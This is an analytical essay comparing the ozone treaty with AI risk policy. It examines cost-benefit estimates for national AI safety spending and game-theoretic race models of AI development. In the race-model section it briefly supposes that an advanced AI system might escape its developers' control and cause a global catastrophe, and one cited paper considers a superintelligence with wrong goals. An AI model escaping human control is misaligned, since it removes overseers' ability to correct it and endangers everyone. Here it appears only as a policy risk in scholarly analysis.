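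Sunstein thinks it remains unclear why American producers supported international controls on CFCs, but he suggests several reasons. They were making progress on safe substitutes, CFCs were not especially profitable, and the Antarctic ozone hole made the companies look bad. They could also expect to sell substitutes abroad if other countries restricted CFCs. DuPont warned that without broad participation in an agreement, production would move to countries that had not signed. European officials suspected that American producers had already developed substitutes in secret.

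Militello even says that the treaty's opponents inside the administration lost because business supported it. Business support made Reagan's decision easier, but it cannot fully explain the treaty he sought, because DuPont had asked only for a freeze and he approved cuts of 50 percent.

Each side's effort to protect its own producers is easier to see in earlier negotiations. The United States had banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and in 1983 it asked other countries to do the same, which would have cost Americans almost nothing. The European Community, which by then emitted more CFCs than the United States, proposed a ban on new production capacity instead. This would have preserved existing producers' market shares.

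Britain resisted strong controls throughout the talks. CFC exports earned it a good deal of foreign exchange, and Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the world's largest producers, had great influence over the government. An aerosol ban would have cost Britain far more than it cost the United States, which already had one.

The whole nation's costs and benefits do not easily explain the British case. Skin cancer from ozone loss mainly threatens light-skinned people, so a calculation like Moore's would probably have favoured controls for Britain too. Sunstein suggests that European governments may have misjudged their own costs and benefits. A simpler explanation is that Britain was protecting ICI, an important exporter. By 1990, when the European Community supported ending all CFC use by 2000, ICI had recognised that it could make money from substitutes.

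The sociologist Reiner Grundmann uses evidence like this to reject Sunstein's account of Montreal. In *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012), a guest post on the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr.'s blog, he argues that cost-benefit analysis was not decisive. He credits a coalition of scientists, American agencies and the United Nations Environment Programme, which he says prevailed despite Reagan's long resistance. He adds that American producers wanted to compete on equal terms with European rivals, that the European Community gave way after Greens entered the German parliament, and that other members outmanoeuvred Britain.

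Grundmann relies on Benedick's history of the negotiations, which is also the source of the "major break" remark. Benedick's account supports Grundmann's view that the coalition deserves most of the credit, but it does not support treating the Council's study as unimportant. The coalition needed support from people who disliked regulation, and the study helped win some of them over.

### The dispute over Kyoto

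Two responses to Sunstein published in 2008 concern the climate half of his comparison. One is *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”* by Daniel Magraw, an environmental lawyer who was a US government official from 1992 to 2001. Magraw says that no commonly accepted cost-benefit analysis strongly influenced American policy on Kyoto. He blames a Congress hostile to regulation, bitter partisanship, and an administration under George W. Bush that distrusted international law and had close ties to the oil industry. When one of Bush's staff asked why he would not sign Kyoto, Bush reportedly replied that it "wouldn't be cool".

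Magraw also corrects the common belief that the Senate rejected Kyoto. The Senate's 95 to 0 vote came before countries agreed on the treaty, and neither Clinton nor Bush ever submitted it for approval. He notes that the Senate had failed to approve the Law of the Sea convention, although industry, environmentalists, the security establishment and both presidents supported it. This is his strongest evidence because it suggests that a treaty can look good for the country and still fail in the Senate.

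The cost estimates for Kyoto were also much further apart than those for ozone. An early Clinton administration analysis put the increase in an average family's yearly energy bill at $70 to $110 by 2010. An industry-funded study put the average cost at $2,700 per household each year. Sunstein considers the industry figure wildly inflated but says it received a great deal of publicity. He can still argue that officials thought Kyoto would be expensive, but what they thought depended partly on which estimates they trusted, and their politics may have influenced that choice.

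In *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Peter Orszag, then director of the Congressional Budget Office, and his colleague Terry Dinan agree with Sunstein that perceived national costs and benefits matter, but they object to how he measures the benefits of limiting climate change. The damage estimates he used account for catastrophe with a single probability, from a survey of experts, that the world would lose a quarter of its income. This treats a small chance of an enormous loss as a modest certain one. Orszag and Dinan suggest treating emission cuts as insurance, which could make the benefits to the United States look much larger. They do not challenge his history of the ozone treaty, but their objection implies that a country can seem to have little at stake because of how analysts average its risks.

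### Whether countries cut CFCs voluntarily

The American papers cannot show whether other governments acted out of national interest. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, tested this by comparing countries' cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s to see whether they fitted Nash behaviour, in which each country does what is best for itself given what the others do. If they did, richer countries should have cut more than poorer countries that valued the ozone layer equally, because they could afford more protection.

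In *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, a working-paper version of their study, Sandler and Murdoch report that national income and two measures of countries' preferences explained most of the variation in cuts. Their result suggests that the first Montreal targets largely formalized cuts that countries were willing to make anyway. Sunstein cites the study to show that many countries cut earlier and further than the treaty required.

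The emissions data were a weak point. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, found that compilers had estimated many of the figures and that these estimates overstated the cuts compared with what countries reported to the United Nations. He also argued that the estimation method helped create the link between cuts and income. Murdoch and Sandler (2009) replied in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol* that governments at the time had to respond to the information available to them, which was this dataset. That may justify using the data to describe what governments believed, but it does not show that countries made the cuts the study set out to explain.

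Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, estimated emission paths with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had a real effect. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why cooperate*, examined whether countries' decisions to ratify depended on one another, and rejected free riding as a motive. Their result is about joining the treaty, so it does not show how much countries would have cut without it. Countries that cut early may have done so because they expected a treaty.

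The aerosol bans of the late 1970s are better evidence of voluntary action, because no treaty was in prospect. The countries that adopted them included the United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden. American aerosol makers quickly found replacements, and the US ban was enough to stop world CFC emissions from growing for several years. Emissions rose again in the early 1980s as other uses of CFCs grew.

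## The case that reducing AI risk pays for a country acting alone

The aerosol bans of the 1970s cost so little that governments hardly needed a calculation to adopt them. A serious AI safety effort could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so the calculation matters more. A few economists and philosophers have applied the method EPA used for ozone to AI. They conclude that a government should spend far more on AI safety than it does now, even if it ignores the benefits to foreigners and people not yet born.

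### A worked example

The calculation needs three US figures. The population is about 340 million. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, figures updated March 2026) values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. One percent of GDP is a little over $310 billion, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed the Stanford economist Charles Jones about AI risk.

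If every American died, the loss would be 340 million lives at $14.2 million each, or about $4.8 quadrillion. That is more than 150 years of GDP. A measure that lowered the probability of this by 0.1 percentage points would save 340,000 American lives on average and be worth about $4.8 trillion, or 16 percent of a year's GDP.

A measure with a one-time cost of 1 percent of GDP would break even if it lowered the probability by 0.0064 percentage points, or about 1 in 16,000. The table shows how this threshold changes under less favourable assumptions.

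| Assumption | Value of a 0.1-point cut in risk | Break-even cut for $310 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies, $14.2 million per life, no delay | $4.8 trillion | 0.0064 points |
| The benefit comes ten years after the cost, 2% discount rate | $4.0 trillion | 0.0078 points |
| The benefit comes ten years after the cost, 7% discount rate | $2.5 trillion | 0.013 points |
| The catastrophe kills five people in nine | $2.7 trillion | 0.012 points |
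| $5 million per life | $1.7 trillion | 0.018 points |
| The last three combined | $0.5 trillion | 0.065 points |

Even in the last row, the measure would pay if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 1,500.

As with ozone protection, the measure can pass a national cost-benefit test even if no other country acts. But a country with a tenth of the population and the same value per life would need ten times the risk reduction to justify spending the same amount.

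The example shows how much risk $310 billion would have to remove, but not how much it would remove.

### Jones's comparison with Covid

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, compares AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic. Covid had a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent, and Americans lost nearly 4 percent of GDP by cutting back their economic activity to avoid it. Many experts think the risk of catastrophe from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so Jones suggests that a similar effort to reduce it could be worthwhile.

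He acknowledges that the analogy is loose. The pandemic was short, and there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. Another difference matters for a country acting alone. People who stayed at home lowered their own chance of catching Covid whatever their neighbours did, but they could not protect themselves this way from a catastrophe that kills everyone.

Jones next values a life at $10 million. At that value, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death, which is more than GDP per person of about $85,000. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, that comes to 5 to 10 percent of income a year. This is the value of removing the whole risk, so it is an upper limit on sensible spending. The amount worth spending depends on how much of the risk money can remove.

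### Jones's model

In the model, one typical person divides their income between consumption and safety. At the end of a period, usually ten years, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't, and safety spending makes the first outcome less likely. The best division is the one where the last dollar spent on safety adds as much to the person's expected future as it takes from their present consumption. Jones rewrites this condition as:

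**safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life**

Effectiveness here is the percentage fall in the risk when safety spending rises by 1 percent. Jones thinks 0.01 is a plausible minimum. He assumes a risk of 1 percent and values a life at 180 times a year's consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). Multiplying effectiveness, risk and the value of life gives 1.8 percent.

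Effectiveness would change as spending rose, so for the full model Jones assumes a curve. Slightly rewritten, it is:

**remaining risk = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × (1 − ξ)^G**

The starting risk is δ₀, and unlimited spending could remove a share φ of it. G is total spending, measured in years of GDP, and ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, the starting risk is 1 percent and φ and ξ are both one half, so spending a year's GDP would lower the risk to 0.75 percent.

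Jones reports these results for the best level of spending, counting only people alive today except in the last row.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, % of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Starting risk 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Starting risk 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
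| $5 million per life | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

He then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each uncertain input at random from a range, such as 0 to 2 percent for the starting risk. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs. In 33 percent of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. When the starting risk could be as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP and the share of runs with no spending fell to 13 percent.

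### A problem with the model's units

Some of Jones's baseline figures are inconsistent with each other. He calculates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth 60 percent of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158 percent of one year's GDP and remove only two-thirds of that risk.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in this March 2025 draft. The model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes safety spending look about ten times cheaper than it is. If both were measured in single years, the first dollar spent in the baseline would return only about 40 cents in benefits, so the best amount to spend would be zero.

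In the worked example, which uses Jones's baseline curve, spending 1 percent of GDP once would lower AI risk by about 0.0035 percentage points, less than the 0.0064 points needed to break even.

The argument still holds after the units are corrected, but it depends more on how large the risk is. With everything else at the baseline, spending starts to pay once the starting risk is a little over 2 percent. At 5 percent, the best amount is about 8 percent of GDP a year. Jones describes his 0 to 2 percent range as conservative and cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. But those questions were not about the next ten years, and the model requires the danger to come in roughly that time.

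The shape of the curve also matters, because it assumes that the first billion dollars does hardly more good than the hundredth. If there are cheap, useful measures that nobody has funded yet, the first billion would do much more. Jones's simpler formula allows for this because it holds effectiveness constant as a percentage. Correcting the units in that formula lowers the answer from 1.8 percent of GDP to 0.18 percent, which is still about $56 billion a year.

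In Gilson's January 2026 interview, Jones still gave an average of just over 8 percent of GDP, with no spending in about a third of the simulations. He also said he could not give the exact number but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The corrected arithmetic supports this weaker claim much better than it supports the 8 percent figure.

### Shulman and Thornley's package of measures

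Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, price a list of measures instead of looking for the best level of spending. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI as possible causes. Using published estimates, mostly by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the combined risk at about 1.85 percent over the next decade. That gives the average American about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe over that decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

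They estimate that the whole package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

1. A catastrophe that kills 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people would kill an American with a probability of at least 5 in 9.
2. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 points therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
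3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
4. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation used in 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. If the government pays all the costs now and the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting at 7 percent reduces this to $646 billion.

The package passes the cost-benefit test, with benefits about 1.6 times its cost. Shulman and Thornley chose inputs that make the test hard to pass. They think a 0.5 percentage point cut in risk is a better estimate. With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

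They argue that the case holds without counting future generations. About 80 percent of the years of life that Americans would gain from avoiding a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people already alive in 2025. Counting only these years leaves a benefit of $517 billion, still more than the cost. They prefer this argument to one based on the huge number of people who might live in the future, partly because many voters do not share a concern for those people. The other argument would also seem to justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and no democratic government could sustain such sacrifices.

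The ozone case depended much more on future people and on the discount rate than the AI case does. When a danger is expected within a decade, discounting does little to reduce the benefit of preventing it. Even a 7 percent annual rate only halves a benefit ten years away.

About $300 billion of the $320 billion in costs they itemise for their package is for preventing pandemics, including monitoring wastewater for new pathogens. Up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. That would fund research on making powerful systems do what people intend and on how the systems work inside, as well as work on policies and institutions. The 0.1-point reduction is for the whole package, so it cannot be attributed to the AI part alone.

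Considered separately, the $10 billion for AI breaks even by the same conservative arithmetic if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. This seems to be the best version of the case for acting alone, because the sum is small and some useful work is probably still unfunded. Shulman and Thornley put current spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year, though this rests on Ord's estimate for 2020.

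Their argument for the pandemic measures, unlike the one for the AI measures, can also draw on past experience. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and the world has had roughly one pandemic that bad each century. They can therefore justify the pandemic spending by the risk of another Covid, without estimating the risk of an unprecedented event.

On the paper's conservative figures, a measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries that shared the cost would gain from it. Other countries might be willing to share the cost because American spending protects their citizens too.

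### Does a value taken from job risks apply to extinction?

The value of a statistical life comes from wage studies that typically concern changes of around 1 in 10,000 in the yearly risk of death, so using it to price the death of everyone seems like a long extrapolation.

The judge Richard Posner, in his 2004 book on catastrophes, thought the value placed on a life should be much lower for very unlikely disasters. People's willingness to pay does not fall in a straight line as a risk shrinks, and he conjectured that they might ask for no compensation at all for tiny risks. He used $50,000 per life to assess the chance that a particle accelerator would destroy the planet. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about a similar danger, rejects this, arguing that a life is worth the same however likely it is to end, and uses $5 million.

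At $50,000 per life, the death of every American would be a loss of only $17 trillion, and a measure costing 1 percent of GDP would have to lower the risk by 1.8 percentage points to break even. Almost nothing in either paper would meet that threshold. But Posner meant his figure for risks far smaller than those people fear from AI. A break-even reduction of 1 in 16,000 would change each person's chance of dying by about as much as the changes in risk that the wage studies measure, even though the outcome is vastly larger than a workplace accident.

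Larger reductions are harder to price this way. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk would not necessarily pay $100,000, more than a year's income, to avoid a 1 in 100 risk. Jones's model allows for this because each further dollar given up reduces well-being more than the last.

Wage studies also cannot show how people value dying together with everyone else. Workers who accept a risky job probably care about how their families would manage without them, which would not be a concern if their families died too. But they also expect their children and their country to outlive them, and extinction would prevent that. Shulman and Thornley think the value should be higher for deaths in a catastrophe. The EPA and the British Treasury have both recommended higher values for deaths from cancer than from accidents, because cancer is a worse way to die, and Shulman and Thornley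 suggest that the same applies to deaths from engineered pandemics and nuclear winter.

Wage studies also don't measure the value of a child's life. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed doubling the adult figure for children, and Kip Viscusi objected that there was "no sound rationale" for it, according to a Federal Register (2026) notice. The dispute makes little difference to the estimated value of preventing extinction, because only about a fifth of Americans are children, so doubling the figure for them would raise the total by about a fifth.

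Counting years of life instead of lives makes more difference. Shulman and Thornley calculate that at $100,000 for each year of life in good health, the 0.1-point reduction would be worth about $412 billion, barely more than the package costs. At $50,000, a figure that American researchers often use to judge medical treatments, it would be worth half as much, which is less than the package costs. They argue that the $50,000 threshold has no principled basis and dates from the mid-1990s, and that many of the individual measures would still be worth their cost at that threshold.

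*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises work like Jones's for assuming that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people, without asking what incentives it would have to harm or help them. If it had reasons to keep people alive, the risk would be smaller, and there would be less reason to pay to reduce it. The danger from people misusing AI, which Jones also counts, would be unchanged.

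### How much risk does the money remove?

Nobody has measured how much a given sum lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe. Jones says only that his figures seem plausible. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that match everything we know about ours, and claim that their package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them, which they call a low bar.

On Jones's baseline curve, $400 billion would lower each American's risk of dying by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume a reduction of at least 0.055 points, about twelve times as much. Some of the gap may be justified, because their package is mostly for pandemics, and researchers understand vaccines and disease surveillance better than they understand how to control an advanced AI. With the corrected units, the package would pay at Shulman and Thornley's rate but not at Jones's.

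Expert surveys give some support to the idea that safety measures help. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated the severity of 24 risks twice on a scale from 1 to 5, the second time supposing that organisations and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts against them. Assuming these efforts lowered the average rating of every risk by between 0.36 and 0.53 points, but the experts still gave each risk at least a 5 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The ratings cover what many organisations and governments could do together and don't include the cost of doing it, so a country can't use them to calculate whether acting alone would pay.

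*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how a single AI company divides its computing power between developing stronger models, safety research and serving customers. In one scenario, customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during an 18-month burst of progress, and the company uses that computing power for safety research, most of it early on. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger is smaller to begin with. Both reductions are far larger than the 0.0064 points needed to break even. Gan built the scenario from judgements about the risk and describes the results as conditional on them. The related *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats the productivity of safety research as unknown from the start.

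The best reply to this uncertainty is that the break-even point is very low. If spending $310 billion has even a 1 in 10 chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 points, and otherwise does nothing, it is worth about 1.5 times its cost. That is a good reason to spend money before anyone can measure the effect, but a weaker reason to spend any particular amount, because nobody could tell a reduction of 0.006 points from no reduction, even afterwards. Many measures that do nothing would also pass such a low threshold. The reply also depends on the measure not making things worse, which is fairly safe to assume for most safety research but less so for a policy that changes who leads in AI.

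### Paying for safety and holding back AI

Jones assumes that people will develop AI anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. In a 2024 paper, he asked whether to accept the risk at all, supposing that AI would raise economic growth to 10 percent a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone. He found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also helped people live longer. His 2025 results do not contradict this, because a government could spend heavily on safety and still want AI to arrive quickly.

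Shulman and Thornley make a similar distinction. The AI measures in their package are research and governance work. They list slowing down dangerous technologies, for instance by paying researchers large salaries to do something else, among the policies that would be too costly to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. They add that very cautious regulation could deprive people alive today of new goods and cures.

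Gan's model shows why the costs differ. Taking computing power for safety research from customers reduces their service but delays no new capability, whereas taking it from work on stronger models delays everything that work would have provided. For the same loss to customers, the best plan that also slows development reduces the risk by at most one percentage point more than taking computing power only from customers. If that holds outside the model, a country could get most of the safety it wants without delaying new capabilities. The model represents rival developers only by capping the delay of any capability at 12 months, so it cannot show how a foreign company would respond.

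Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, go further. They find that a planner maximising humanity's long-run welfare, with realistic aversion to risk, would pay a great deal to lower the chance of extinction. If nothing could bring that chance down to zero, the planner might prefer not to develop AI that can do all human work. The main exception is when people's wellbeing can rise without limit as they get richer, because then the gains from AI can outweigh the risk of extinction. But the planner decides for everyone, while a single country can only decide not to develop such AI at home.

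Funding research avoids part of this difficulty, because foreign companies can use what American researchers learn, while American limits on development bind only companies in the United States. Jones told Gilson that the AI companies are in a classic prisoner's dilemma, because each expects the others to carry on if it slows down and thinks it might be safer than they are. He suggested taxing AI chips to fund safety research and slowing the race through international agreements like those on nuclear weapons.

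## The case that acting alone on AI does not pay

If countries face the dilemma that Jones sees among AI companies, a country that slows down alone gives up much of AI's benefit but removes little of the danger, because its rivals carry on. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that if the United States stopped alone it would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced plans for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues,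 2026) quotes the think tank's response as an example of the usual objection to a moratorium.

The objection is that, in the national formula, the risk reduction attributable to slowing down alone is close to zero or even negative, and the cost is far larger than that of some safety research.

### Harms that add up and harms that depend on the least careful

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods by which countries' efforts determine the supply. Some goods depend on the combined efforts of all countries, while others, which he calls weakest links, depend on the countries that contribute least. Eradicating a contagious disease is a weakest-link good because one country where the disease survives can reinfect the rest. At the opposite extreme are goods that one country or a few can supply for everybody. A review of the book points out that even then,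 leaders would rather have another country pay if it could.

Ozone protection depends on countries' combined efforts, so any country's cut in CFCs helped. AI risk may not work this way. Suppose that countries A and B are each building AI systems with a 5 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe, and that A spends heavily to lower its own chance to 1 percent. If the two risks are independent, the total risk falls from 9.75 percent to 5.95 percent, and A has done a lot of good alone. If the total depends only on the less careful project, it stays at 5 percent and A has wasted its money. And if A's caution tempts B to hurry, the total risk could rise.

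Which case applies probably depends on the kind of catastrophe. A terrorist who wants help making a weapon can use whichever capable system has the weakest safeguards. The answer is less clear for loss of control, because any sufficiently advanced system might escape its developers' control, including one built by the careful country. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that the least cautious developer will determine the outcome. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. People who dismissed safety concerns ran several of them. But few organisations have the resources to build the most advanced systems, so the least careful developer that matters is one of a small group.

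### A race in numbers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model of such a race in *Racing to the precipice* (2013; journal version 2016). Shulman later wrote the cost-benefit paper with Thornley.

Each team in the model has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI is safe with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everybody. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

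Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader, with a lead of Δ, chooses the safety level s that is best for it.

1. The rival can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ.
2. Winning that way is worth just under s − Δ to the rival.
3. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s to the rival.
4. The rival therefore holds back as long as s is no more than Δ ÷ e.

The leader picks the highest safety level that keeps it ahead of the rival, which is the smaller of Δ ÷ e and 1. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

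| Leader's lead | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |

A leader can be careful only in proportion to its lead. More competitors also raise the risk of disaster. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, enmity is 1 and everyone's capability is public, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

The model does not include a leader that chooses to be more careful than this, but its rules imply what would happen, for example with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5.

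| Leader's safety level | Winner | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (its best choice) | Leader | 40% | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | Rival | 60% | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | Rival | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | Rival | 30% | 0.35 |

Of these choices, a little extra caution is the worst for the leader and carries the highest chance of disaster, because the rival can win but has to cut corners to do it. Complete caution lowers the total risk, since the rival doesn't need to rush as much, but the leader's payoff still falls from 0.60 to 0.35 because the rival wins.

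In this example, restraint does benefit the team that is behind. If that team drops out for good, the leader can choose complete safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero. The trailing team's own payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.50, because it was going to lose anyway and now loses to a safe AI. The leader would have to be sure that the other team could not come back, because a leader that relaxed would be easy to overtake. If China is behind the United States, then in this model China has the better reason to act alone, which is not how the debate usually goes.

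These numbers illustrate a mechanism and do not estimate the real risk. The model assumes that developers give up one unit of speed for each unit of safety, but nobody knows the actual rate.

### When a leader's restraint lowers the total risk

The political scientist Robert Trager and his co-authors have relaxed several of these assumptions. In Armstrong's model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so the state with the lower score sometimes wins. When luck matters a lot, a state gains little by cutting corners, so both stay fairly careful. Both take more risks when a small advantage almost guarantees victory.

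The model also covers a race in which the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster as well as the winner's. This makes the race more dangerous in the model, even though every country's caution now counts, because each state bears only part of the consequences of its own choice. When neither state knows how capable it is and enmity is 0.9, each chooses a safety level 45 percent lower if both states' choices count equally than if only the winner's counts.

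A government also has to act on its estimate of its lead, which may be wrong. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of long-range missiles in the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, when it learned of the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. A country deciding whether it can safely slow down on AI could likewise overestimate or underestimate its lead. The lead here means how much safety the leader could add before a rival overtook it. Test scores can rank the models that companies have released, but they don't measure this.

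Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study a race that unfolds over time. Each state gradually learns more about the technology and decides in each period whether to deploy it or wait until it is safer. What happens when the state that is behind catches up depends on two things:

- If enmity is moderate, or the state behind is weak, that state waits while it is behind and takes risks only once it has caught up. A leader that slows down and lets it catch up raises the total risk.
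- If enmity is high and the state behind is fairly capable, that state gambles on a risky version because it cannot win otherwise. Letting it catch up lowers the total risk.

A leader's restraint can therefore be dangerous when the rival is mild and helpful when the rival is bitter, which is nearly the opposite of the usual advice. It is hard to say which kind of rivalry the United States and China have. People who most fear Chinese dominance would presumably rate the enmity as high, and if they also think China is close behind, under this model they have a reason to let it catch up.

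In the same model, safety research can sometimes increase the overall risk. In one example with enmity at 0.3, both states deploy the most powerful version they can build whenever its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent the state behind holds back, and above 20 percent the leader does too. Research that lowered the chance from 21 to 16 percent would therefore lead both states to stop holding back, and the overall risk would rise. Further improvements would lower it. A government that pays for safety research and shares the results might raise the risk before reducing it, though nobody knows whether this would happen with real AI systems.

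There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind that paid more immediately but built up a risk of up to 10, 60 or 90 percent. The researchers attribute unsafe choices to early habits, the opponent's behaviour, fear of falling behind and attitudes to risk. However, the risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would fall on everyone.

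### What a year of delay costs

If a country halts AI development for a year and nothing else changes, it gets every later benefit a year late. Suppose AI will eventually make national income 10 percent higher than it would otherwise be. A one-year delay then costs about 10 percent of one year's GDP in total, however long the gain takes to build up. This estimate ignores discounting and ordinary economic growth, which roughly cancel out at a 2 percent discount rate.

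The size of the gain is very uncertain. Growiec and Prettner note that AI can seem to have limited potential to speed up growth in models where it replaces human tasks one at a time, as industrial robots did. If AI could do every job better than people, they think output might grow nearly as fast as computing power, which has historically grown 20 to 30 percent a year. Jones assumed 10 percent in his 2024 paper. The table uses the figures from the earlier worked example, with US GDP of about $31 trillion and a loss of $4.8 quadrillion if every American died.

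| AI eventually raises US income by | Cost of a one-year delay | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.3 trillion | 0.0064 points |
| 10% | $3.1 trillion | 0.064 points |
| 100% | $31 trillion | 0.64 points |
| 400% | $124 trillion | 2.6 points |

Growth of 10 percent a year for ten years, instead of the usual 2 percent or so, would give roughly the third row, and growth of 20 percent a year would give the fourth. Those two rows overstate the cost somewhat, because people who are already several times richer gain less from each extra dollar.

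Delay can also lead to more deaths. About three million Americans die each year. If AI will eventually lead to medicine that prevents one in a hundred of those deaths, a one-year delay means 30,000 more deaths, a loss of about $430 billion at the same $14.2 million per life. If it prevents one in ten, the loss is $4.3 trillion, more than the lost income in the second row. Placing a high value on each life raises the estimated benefit of preventing a catastrophe, but also the estimated cost of delaying cures.

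A country that stops developing more powerful AI could reduce the cost by continuing to use the systems it has, since most of the near-term income may come from using them widely. It could also buy newer systems from abroad, though it would then depend on a rival. But a halt could cost more than the table shows if the country meant to pause only temporarily and never regained its lead.

Suppose AI will raise income by 10 percent, so that a one-year halt costs $3.1 trillion. If the halt lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, its benefit is worth $4.8 trillion and the country has a net gain of $1.7 trillion. If the risk stays the same because others carry on, the country loses $3.1 trillion. If the halt lets a less careful rival take the lead and this raises the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the country loses $7.9 trillion.

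Uncertainty therefore matters more here than it did for safety research. A research programme that either works or does nothing can be worth funding even with a 1 in 10 chance of working. A halt that will either lower or raise the risk by 0.1 points needs about an 82 percent chance of lowering it to break even. The race models don't justify that much confidence for a country with a small lead.

### Waiting for the other side to stop

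The heads of two AI companies have said much the same about themselves. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard. That September, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and global cooperation, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic committed itself to the first step, which slows a company down least, regardless of what others did.

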